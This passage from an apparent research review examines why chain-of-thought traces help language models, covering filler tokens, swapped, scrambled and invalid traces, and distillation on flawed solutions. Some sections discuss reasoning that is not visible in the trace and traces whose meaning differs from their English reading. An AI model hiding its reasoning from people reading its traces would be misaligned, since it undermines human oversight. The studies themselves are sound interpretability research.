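| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

The model pretrained with pauses, and given them again before the answer, improved on eight of nine tasks. When the pauses were used in pretraining but left out afterwards, they clearly helped on only two tasks, so most of the benefit came from the pauses before the answer. Ordinary dots did not help a model trained in the usual way.

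The largest gain was in finding answers in a passage, where a model can examine several parts of the text at once. The gain on GSM8K was only one point, about the size of the variation between runs, whereas written solutions had raised the score of Cobbe and colleagues' larger model by 15 points. The models differ too much for a precise comparison, but the contrast is consistent with grade-school problems requiring mostly serial work.

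### Filler in recent models

Early commercial models didn't benefit from filler, and Lanham and colleagues' result with dots was typical. Some newer models do benefit, without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them, and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted between the problem and the answer. Dots, meaningless Latin text, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well.

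A reader suggested that the prompt might just have led the model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this by saying in the instructions that filler would follow and then leaving it out. Accuracy without the filler was 45.8%, so the gain came from the tokens themselves.

Filler improves accuracy much less than real reasoning does. When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the same problems, a gain of 45.4 points. The gain from filler was 5.8 points, about 13% as large. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no measurable gain from filler. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 7 points on the competition problems but dropped by 21 points on generated arithmetic.

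Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, filler | 4-digit multiplication, direct | 4-digit multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
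| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic. That figure is less reliable because the researchers couldn't write the opening of the model's replies, which may have affected which replies they could count. GPT-5.5 did so well when answering directly that it had almost no room to improve on these tasks.

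Extra computation about the question can't explain all of these effects. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication after the researchers prevented the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question. The choice of filler could also change how a model replied. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, Qwen3.5-397B stopped giving short answers, and its multiplication accuracy fell from about 90% to almost zero.

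*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides better evidence that models can calculate while processing filler. One of its tasks is a chain of equations. In a shortened example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79, so the values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. It also raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 31% to 46%, although counting hadn't helped that model with Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic.

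They then applied the model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers to see which token each vector made most likely. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before correct answers. When the answer was wrong, both numbers had usually appeared but the sum had not.

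To test whether the model used these vectors, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of equation problems that differed in one intermediate value and copied the vectors stored at the filler positions from one problem to the other. This changed 34.7% of the answers. Only 6.4% became the other problem's answer, but that answer rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible replies. The filler positions therefore held information specific to the problem, even though the filler text was the same for every problem.

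The doubling of accuracy on a chain of equations is consistent with the theory that filler adds no serial steps, because the chain has only four operations and the model has about 60 layers. With filler, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a direct answer, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison covers only one task, but it fits the distinction between parallel and serial work well.

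### Written results as stored variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, propose that the useful tokens in a chain of thought work like variables in a program, which store a value for later use. The multiplication 47 × 36 illustrates their tests, with a row of dots added for comparison:

| Version | Text before the answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
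| Full steps | Multiply 47 by 6 to get 282. Multiply 47 by 30 to get 1410. Add them to get 1692. | 1692 |
| Words removed | 47×6=282, 47×30=1410, 282+1410=1692 | 1692 |
| Dots for steps | . . . . . . . . . . . . | 1692 only if the model can do the whole calculation within its layers |
| 282 miscopied | 47×6=228, 47×30=1410, 228+1410= | 1638 if the model reads its own text |

Many models can multiply two-digit numbers directly, so they might answer 1692 in every row. Zhu and colleagues used larger problems to avoid this. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model, to multiply numbers and to find the path through a grid of numbers with the highest total. The model was almost always right with intermediate steps, but without them it began to do poorly when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger multiplications.

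Removing the words from the multiplication steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, lowered accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it. The model was trained on traces in this shorter form, so it did not need phrases such as "add up partial results". In problems about people and objects, the words may also record what each number refers to, so removing them could reduce accuracy more.

The researchers then replaced written results with latent tokens, each a single vector that encodes the digits of a result. Accuracy barely changed on multiplication but fell by 9% on 4-by-5 grids. When they merged neighbouring results on a larger grid, so that the model had to do up to three times as much work between tokens, the model almost always failed on values of three or more digits. The form of the intermediate results mattered little, but the model needed enough of them to keep each calculation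 short.

The most direct test changed one number in the written steps and let the model continue from there. Replacements for longer numbers kept the original length and first digit, so 228 could replace 282. In one problem, after a carried 2 was changed to a 4, the model calculated 8493 × 7 as 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry requires.

Altering an intermediate value changed the final answer as predicted in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplications of two four-digit numbers (74%). In 1,291 of the 2,616 failures, the model took a shortcut. For example, it used an altered carry for the next digit of 7967 × 1000 but then copied 7967 and appended the zeros. A model may thus write a value it doesn't need, and an error in that value does no harm. Most of the other failures were mistakes in adding or assembling the partial results, so they aren't evidence that the model ignored the altered number.

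These results come from a small model that learned one fixed method for each task. A more capable model may use the steps as variables and still recover from a bad value by recalculating it, as Gemini 3 Flash did in Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests.

### State that need not match its English meaning

If tokens store values, the model and a human reader could interpret them differently. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write down intermediate results, leave out much of the mental work behind them, and perhaps use private abbreviations, so an outsider could easily misread the board.

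In their account, the text so far is the model's entire state, meaning everything the next round of computation can depend on. The model also keeps vectors from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them from the same text. Brauer and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the account. The vectors at the dots hold useful values, but those values are determined by the question and the number of dots, and the dots themselves record no new result.

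Levy and colleagues illustrate private meanings with a program that adds 10 to every number it stores and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. To multiply 47 by 36, it would store the partial products 282 and 1410 as 292 and 1420, then answer 1692, which is correct. A reader would call both stored numbers wrong. But if someone "corrected" 292 to 282, the program would still subtract 10, and its answer would fall to 1682.

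The example proves that useful steps can look false, but it doesn't show that language models write such steps. Levy and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that training on human text may lead models to use words in their ordinary sense. Zhu and colleagues' model did mostly treat altered numbers as ordinary numbers, but it had learned from traces of ordinary arithmetic, so it would have been surprising if it had given numbers a private meaning.

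### Predictions for wrong, irrelevant and empty steps

The three explanations predict different effects when the faulty steps are in the model's own reasoning.

| Explanation | Wrong steps | Irrelevant steps | Empty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Help as much as correct steps of the same length | Help as much as correct steps of the same length | Help as much as correct steps of the same length |
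| Stored variables | Lead to a predictable wrong answer, unless the model recalculates or doesn't need the value | Provide no useful values, so they help little | Help only if the model can do the work within its layers |
| State over Tokens | Can help if the model wrote them in a code it can read back, but an outside change should disrupt them | Can help if they encode something useful to the model | Add a little computing capacity but record no results |

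Extra computation can't be the main benefit of chain of thought on ordinary mathematics. Opus 4.5 kept only 13% of its gain from chain of thought when filler replaced the reasoning, and in Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, one false equation lowered some small models' scores by more than 50 points. Extra computation can provide nearly the whole benefit on problems like 3SUM, but only because the necessary calculations don't depend on one another.

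The variable account better explains the results with inserted errors, including why models follow wrong numbers more often on hard tasks, where they can't easily recalculate them. It has more difficulty explaining why models that learn from irrelevant traces still answer well. Levy and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that a trace's ordinary meaning can differ from its use. But a correct answer after an irrelevant trace doesn't establish that the trace contains a code, because the model might have ignored the trace and answered directly, or benefited only from the extra tokens.

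State over Tokens is therefore hard to refute with accuracy scores alone, because a hidden code could explain almost any success with strange-looking steps. Training on swapped traces, or on traces with random digits, can show whether a model needs traces that match the problem. To show that the model uses a hidden code, researchers would have to identify what a particular token stands for, change that token, and predict the new answer, as Zhu and colleagues did with ordinary numbers.

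## Small models trained on valid, swapped and scrambled traces

To test whether a model needs traces that match its problems, researchers must be able to tell valid traces from invalid ones. This is difficult with ordinary written reasoning, and even Jia and Mu's automatic sorting of responses depended heavily on how they worded the instructions. In formal tasks, a program can check every step against fixed rules. These tasks are also simple enough for small models to learn starting from random weights, so everything such a model knows about the task comes from data the researchers control.

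Swapped traces are well formed but belong to a different problem. Training on them helped as much as training on valid traces in a study of mazes, but was worse than training without traces in a study of word problems.

### Mazes and word problems that a program can check

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell is either free or a wall, and the answer is a series of moves from the start to the goal. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

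f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest score from the open list to a closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

A trace records each of these operations as a "create" or "close" entry with the cell's coordinates and its values of g and h. In a corridor of three cells, the trace would have a create entry and then a close entry for (0,0), then for (1,0), then for (2,0). The checker replays the entries on its own two lists. If the entry for creating (2,0) came straight after the one for closing (0,0), the checker would reject the trace, because those cells aren't neighbours. It also rejects traces that enter a wall, close a cell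 that isn't on the open list, or lead to a different path from the one in the answer.

The word problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built for *Physics of Language Models* to imitate GSM8K. (They are a different team from the Ye and colleagues who tested wrong steps in prompts.) The generator records which quantities depend on which. It does all arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. The following example is reworded from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of gut). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. An estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

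1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16.
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14.

This problem takes five operations, none of which involves the walruses. The checker requires each step to use only names already defined in the trace, use exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, and get the arithmetic right. The trace must also end with the requested quantity. If step 5 gave 15, it would fail on arithmetic. If step 4 added A and w, it would also fail, even though A and Q are both 21. But the checker doesn't test how a step combines its quantities, so a trace that multiplies the wrong pairs can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

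The maze models had about 380 million parameters, and most trained on 500,000 mazes. The iGSM models had 124 million parameters and trained on about 51 million problems, each with at most 15 operations.

### Right answers after invalid steps

Even models trained only on valid traces sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer, and did so more often on problems longer than those in training.

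| Test problems | In the training range? | Correct answers | Valid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, 15 operations | Yes | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| iGSM, 20 operations | No | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| iGSM, 23 operations | No | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| Mazes, traces of 1,000–3,500 tokens | Yes | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| Mazes, traces of 3,500–4,000 tokens | No | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| Mazes, traces of 4,000–4,500 tokens | No | 16.2% | 51.8% |

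In iGSM, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. The errors suggest that the model did not often find the answer without its trace. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had an invalid trace. In 377 of these, a step used the wrong quantities, but the mistake was nearly always harmless. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, and in another 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. A further 352 traces didn't parse. One of them used a capital U after defining only a small u, in a problem where every quantity was 0.

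When an error in the steps doesn't change the result, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model ignored those steps. Validity also still predicted accuracy in the study. At 23 operations, the answer was right after 94% of valid traces but only 32% of invalid ones. Some of that 32% must be luck, because multiplying by zero makes 0 a common answer, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

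The size of the gap is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues reported both a right answer and a valid trace on 76.8% of 23-operation problems, but the figure was only 39.7% in the later study, which used the same training recipe. A second run of the recipe got 47.3% of answers right, more than 10 points below the first. Still, between 68% and 71% of correct answers had a valid trace in all three of the later study's runs.

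The mazes provide more direct evidence that a model's answer can differ from the result of its trace. Across five types of test maze, about 8% of one model's outputs contained a trace that followed every rule of A* but led to a different path from the one in the answer.

### Traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training problems, so that every maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of another maze, with a different start, goal and walls. They ran this test with two kinds of training maze. Wilson mazes have no loops. "SF-style" mazes, named after an earlier model called Searchformer, have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. They also tested the models on types of maze absent from training, including "DFS" mazes, which have long corridors, and "Drunkard" mazes, which look like caves with open chambers.

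| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | DFS | Drunkard | SF-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Valid | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| SF-style | Valid | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| SF-style | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, the retained gain is (83.3 − 10.0) / (79.9 − 10.0), or about 105%, although none of the swapped model's traces were valid. The models trained on SF-style mazes differed most on Drunkard mazes, where they scored 62.1% after training on valid traces and 95.4% after training on swapped ones. The swapped model still scored higher when the researchers started from different random weights (66.3% against 87.8%), and it scored 92.5% with a different shuffle of the traces. They didn't report results for an SF-style model trained without traces, so the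 retained gain can't be calculated for this group.

Swapping only some of the traces led to lower accuracy than swapping all of them. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. With all of them swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that from valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a mixture can neither rely on its trace nor learn to ignore it, since nothing in the problem indicates which kind of trace will follow.

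In iGSM, swapped traces gave no such benefit. The table shows accuracy by the number of operations in the problem.

| Operations | Valid traces | No traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 66.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 36.6 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Mixed test, up to 15 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 81.7 |

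On the mixed test, the retained gain is (81.7 − 87.6) / (100.0 − 87.6), or about −48%. This exaggerates the harm, because valid traces could add only 12.4 points on a test of mostly short problems. At exactly 15 operations, where valid traces added 74 points, the retained gain is −6%. Beyond the training range, the accuracy of both the swapped-trace and no-trace models fell to about what always answering 0 would score.

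*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* emphasises that the swapped model answered 82% of familiar problems correctly even though its traces were about other problems. This shows that a right answer can follow an irrelevant trace, but a model with no trace did better, so the irrelevant steps can't explain the 82%. Using traces with the same number of operations as the real solution didn't help either (81.4%).

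### Why the two tasks might disagree

The iGSM study proposes that an unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, while a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of calculations than the model's layers can complete without writing down results. This would explain why swapped traces fail beyond 15 operations. It doesn't explain why the model needed traces for the mazes at all, if it can still find 83% of the paths when it gets nothing useful from its trace.

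The result may be partly due to a weak baseline. The model trained without traces scored only 10.0% on the mazes, perhaps because it learned badly for some reason other than the missing traces. A test with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already undergone ordinary pretraining, supports this explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

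| Training traces | Wilson | DFS | Drunkard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Valid | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

On all three types of maze, swapped traces did worse than training on paths alone, though on SF-style mazes both models solved fewer than 1%. On DFS mazes, the only one of the three where valid traces helped much, the retained gain was −8%, close to the iGSM result. Valmeekam and colleagues call these findings largely consistent with their others. They point out that swapped traces gave a large improvement over the untuned model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes, but training on paths alone did too. They suggest that Qwen3's pretraining data may have included maze problems, so the model needed to learn only the answer format.

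The remaining explanations are conjecture. One is that a maze answer may itself serve partly as a chain of thought, because it is a path, and the model can use the moves it has already written to track its position before choosing the next. An iGSM answer is a single number from 0 to 22, so without a useful trace the model has to finish the whole calculation before it writes the answer.

Swapped traces could also help a maze model learn the grid. Every trace shows which cells are neighbours and how distances change from one cell to the next, even if it comes from a different maze. A model that starts from random weights has to learn this from its training data, and the paths alone contain far less of this information. Maze traces are also often thousands of tokens long, so they may provide room for parallel computation, as filler tokens do.

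Swapped traces may become a kind of filler. The model trained on them wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth for two unrelated iGSM problems, one about the bones of sharks and the other about newts and lizards. Training should have this effect, because if traces have no connection with the questions, the most probable trace is the same for every question, and the researchers always had the model choose its most probable token. Training a maze model with dots in place of its traces would show how much of the gain comes from length alone, but neither study reports such a test.

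The most likely reason swapped traces beat valid ones on unfamiliar mazes is that a model trained on valid traces comes to depend on them and does worse when it can't write them properly. A model that has learned to ignore its trace doesn't have this problem. Across the test mazes, 31% of outputs from the SF-style model trained on valid traces were malformed, compared with 4% from the one trained on swapped traces. In a separate test, a model trained on valid traces for Wilson mazes was given 100 grids with a start and a goal but no maze. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

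That test also undermines the common assumption that a longer trace means a harder problem. On familiar Wilson mazes, the model's traces were longer when A* needed more operations, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). On SF-style mazes, the correlation fell to 0.02.

### Scrambled openings

Unlike swapped traces, the scrambled traces in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* keep the material specific to the problem but make part of it unreadable. The researchers shuffled together all the tokens in the first part of each training trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The models learned to write the same kind of jumble followed by normal sentences, so none of their traces passed the checker.

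| Share of sentences scrambled | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations | Retained gain at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 100% |
| 10% | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 100% |
| 30% | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 68% |
| 50% | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 25% |
| 75% | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −33% |
| 100% | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | −27% |
| No trace at all | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 0% |

Scrambling 10% of the sentences did not lower scores, even on problems longer than those in training. At 30%, the model kept about two-thirds of the gain from traces at 15 operations and 39% of it at 20. With half the sentences scrambled, it did better than a model without traces only on problems of the lengths seen in training. The scores near zero at 75% and above are partly due to these models usually not finishing their output on the longer problems.

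The traces scrambled at the 10% level were faulty in a narrow sense, since about four-fifths of their tokens were still in order and a single unreadable block is enough to fail the checker. The unreadable blocks were also of some use to the model. In one problem, the solution required the number of supermarkets on Wall Street, which is 22 + 14, or 13 modulo 23. The model wrote no readable sentence for this step, but its jumble contained 22, 14 and 13. The first readable sentence then used 13 as the value of B, a letter the trace had never defined, and the final answer was right. In another problem, the model used 5 from the jumble where the correct value was 19, and this led to a wrong answer.

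Both examples fit the idea that intermediate tokens act as stored variables, since a scrambled trace can still hold values from the problem and a swapped one doesn't. But two examples don't establish how the model usually worked, and nobody tested whether changing a number in a scrambled trace would change the answer.

Models also tolerate errors that stay in one place better than errors that spread. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) tested this with traces for addition, mixed arithmetic and finding the median of a list. "Static" noise corrupted individual parts of a trace and left the later steps unchanged. Models trained on such traces did well unless nearly all the examples were noisy and the noise in each was close to its maximum. "Dynamic" noise carried each error into the later steps, as a miscalculation normally would. When every example had dynamic noise,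 an intensity above 0.5 destroyed performance on all three tasks. This may be because a static error visibly contradicts the next step, so the model can still learn the correct rule from the rest of the trace.

### Unneeded steps and the question of planning

A trace can also contain true steps that the question doesn't need, like working out the number of walruses in the manatee problem. The iGSM study trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, in an order that respected their dependencies. The model scored 86.5% on problems with 15 operations, 12 points below the model trained on minimal traces, but 68.7% on problems with 23 operations, 11 points above it. A second run scored 67.0% at 23 operations. The extra steps may have helped on the 23-operation problems by making the training traces longer, so long problems were less unfamiliar, but the study doesn't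 test this.

These models bear on Ye and colleagues' claim that a model must work out which quantities it needs before it starts writing. They inferred this because their iGSM models almost always wrote the shortest solution, leaving out quantities that the question didn't need. They argued that memorising solutions couldn't explain the model's success, because the harder version of the dataset has more than 90 trillion solution templates and the model also solved longer problems than any in its training.

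They also looked for the plan inside the model. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors to predict whether a given quantity was necessary. On ordinary questions, the classifier was right about 95% of the time or more using vectors from before the model had written anything. When the model did write an unneeded step, the classifier had usually marked that quantity as necessary, which suggests that the mistake was already in the plan.

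The iGSM study raises two objections to the earlier work. The first is that the training traces were minimal, so the model may have learned to write minimal solutions by imitation. On problems with 15 operations, a model trained only on traces that calculated everything wrote minimal solutions 40% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on minimal traces. The second is that the standard questions always ask for the last quantity in the chain of dependencies, so a model could look selective simply by calculating towards the end.

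To separate these possibilities, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems had more irrelevant sentences. At least 89% of the unneeded quantities belonged to the chain for the original question, so the model did tend somewhat to calculate towards the usual endpoint. But more than 90% of its solutions to the new questions still had no unneeded steps, which would be impossible for a model that always calculated towards that endpoint. The objections therefore weaken short solutions as proof of planning, but mostly don't affect the evidence from the classifier.

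### Wrong traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, applied the same approach to models that had already learned ordinary language. The models were trained to answer questions about a supplied text. Each training trace had two steps, one naming the type of question and the other quoting facts from the text. For instance, a question might ask who else employed a man while he worked at a university. The correct trace classifies this as a "during" question and quotes the relevant line, which is about his job at a museum. The incorrect trace names another type and quotes an irrelevant line, but it is still followed by the correct answer, the museum.

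| Model and dataset | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp (overlapping events) | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO (web searches) | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI (short puzzles) | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

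Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the six comparisons, which supports the claim that they don't reliably lower accuracy. Correct traces clearly helped only Qwen3 on MARCO, where incorrect traces produced 74% of that gain, so these tasks provide little evidence about how much of a gain survives when traces are incorrect. In the other comparisons, correct traces made almost no difference or lowered accuracy. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B on CoTemp, accuracy was 82.9% without traces, 82.0% with correct ones and 79.3% with incorrect ones.

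The study's best-known figure is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. As worded, this is a share of all test problems, so it can be low simply because the model seldom writes a correct trace. On bAbI, models trained on correct traces picked out the right facts only 24.7% of the time. Bhambri and colleagues also report that the correctness of traces and answers was statistically independent in two models trained on incorrect traces, as one would expect of models that learned from traces with no useful connection to the answer.

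Their other experiment compared how well different traces train a model with how well they help people understand its answers. They fine-tuned models on traces from DeepSeek-R1, on summaries and explanations of those traces, and on their own two-step traces. The R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in all but one model, and the two-step traces gave the lowest. Four groups of 25 people then each rated one kind of trace on five-point scales. The R1 traces scored about 3.3 for helping readers understand the model's answer, and the two-step traces scored about 4.9.

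### Whether to read traces as thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the maze and question-answering results to argue that researchers should stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They dispute the assumption that a person can read a trace to learn how the model reached its answer. In its report on R1, for instance, DeepSeek treated the word "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that after the model writes "aha", the only change for its next step is one more token in its context. They also argue that, because developers reward right answers but usually not the steps, any readable meaning in a trace may be left over from human text in the training data.

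They think the habit does practical harm. In a study they cite, people who saw a model's trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers. They therefore recommend checking the answer itself, with a program if possible, and letting developers optimise traces for accuracy even if this makes the traces unreadable. They don't deny that traces improve accuracy, or that researchers can usefully study how. Their criticism doesn't apply to summaries written for users or to actions such as calls to other software.

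In place of thinking, they tentatively suggest that a trace is an addition to the prompt which makes a right answer more likely:

P(solution | task + addition) > P(solution | task)

This is compatible with nearly every result on faulty reasoning, which is a weakness because it doesn't predict which additions will help. A valid derivation satisfies the inequality as easily as a meaningless string does.

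The iGSM results count against the broader reading of their position, that the meaning of a trace hardly matters. At 20 operations, a model trained on valid traces scored 83.3%, compared with 16.5% for one trained on swapped traces and 18.0% for one trained without traces. Nearly the whole difference came from the trace's content about the problem. Kambhampati also co-wrote that study, and he and his coauthors explicitly decline to conclude that chain of thought doesn't matter. They make the narrower claim that a trace can be useful without being a correct derivation, and that a right answer doesn't guarantee valid steps on unfamiliar problems. The results from scrambled traces and longer test problems support this well.

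The argument about "aha" is also less decisive than it seems. If the model carries forward only the text, as Levy and colleagues hold, then the text must contain the results of earlier steps in some form, or the model must work them out again. A reader may misunderstand how the text stores these results, but that doesn't mean the words are useless to the model.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to large models. The models trained from scratch were tiny, and each learned one rigid format for one artificial task. The iGSM study warns against applying its results directly to leading systems. Qwen3-8B already behaved differently from the small maze models. After training on valid traces, it solved 99.3% of DFS mazes, a type it hadn't trained on, and all of those solutions had valid traces. The small model had solved 54.0%, with valid traces in 92.0% of those cases. But on the cave-like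 Drunkard mazes, only 33.7% of Qwen3-8B's correct paths followed a valid trace. Reinforcement learning raised the small models' accuracy further but didn't reliably make their traces more valid.

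## Fine-tuning pretrained models on flawed solutions

To teach reasoning, developers normally start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it on long solutions written by a stronger one. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. It usually has four steps:

1. The developers collect problems with known answers.
2. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem.
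3. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and discards the solutions that got them wrong.
4. The student trains to imitate the remaining solutions, sometimes as preparation for reinforcement learning.

The third step, called rejection sampling, checks only the final answer. If student models learn as much from the discarded solutions as from the kept ones, the filter wastes data and the training can't depend on correct answers. The reasoning steps might still have to be valid.

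These students can already write out steps, so the baseline for retained gain here is the same student before training, not direct answering.

### Changing the digits, the order and the subject

The best-known test is by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics solutions generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Each solution contained long reasoning, including false starts and checks, followed by a tidy write-up. They trained other copies of Qwen on an equal number of solutions with wrong answers, or on damaged versions of the correct ones.

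To damage the thoughts locally, the researchers replaced digits with random ones or removed sentences containing words such as "wait". For the other changes, they had a language model divide the thoughts into steps, then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the final solution unchanged. The averages below cover AIME 2024 and three other mathematics tests.

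| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | Average | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 16.7 | 54.2 | 0% |
| Correct | 40.0 | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 | 73% |
| 50% of digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 | −424% |
| All "wait" sentences removed | 33.3 | 63.0 | 72% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 | 16% |
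| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 | −38% |
| All steps from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 | −79% |

Li and colleagues report an average score of 56.7 for the model before fine-tuning, but the four scores they give for it average 54.2. Training on solutions with wrong answers keeps about three quarters of the gain if the baseline is 54.2, and 67% if it is 56.7. With the 56.7 baseline, a model trained on solutions with every step shuffled scores slightly lower than it did before fine-tuning.

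The smaller differences are unreliable. AIME 2024 makes up a quarter of the average but has only 30 questions, so the 10-point gap between correct and wrong answers on that test is three questions. Removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences gave an average of 62.3, and removing half gave 65.9. There is no obvious reason why removing more should help, so differences of 3 or 4 points, including the 3.2 points between correct and wrong answers, may well be noise. The losses from shuffled, deleted and irrelevant steps are much larger.

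Two rows of the table count against the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Solutions whose digits were all random kept their structure, including their order, wording and self-checks, but produced by far the worst score. If the final answers were randomized too, the student would have learned to write random answers however well it reasoned, which may trivially explain part of the low score.

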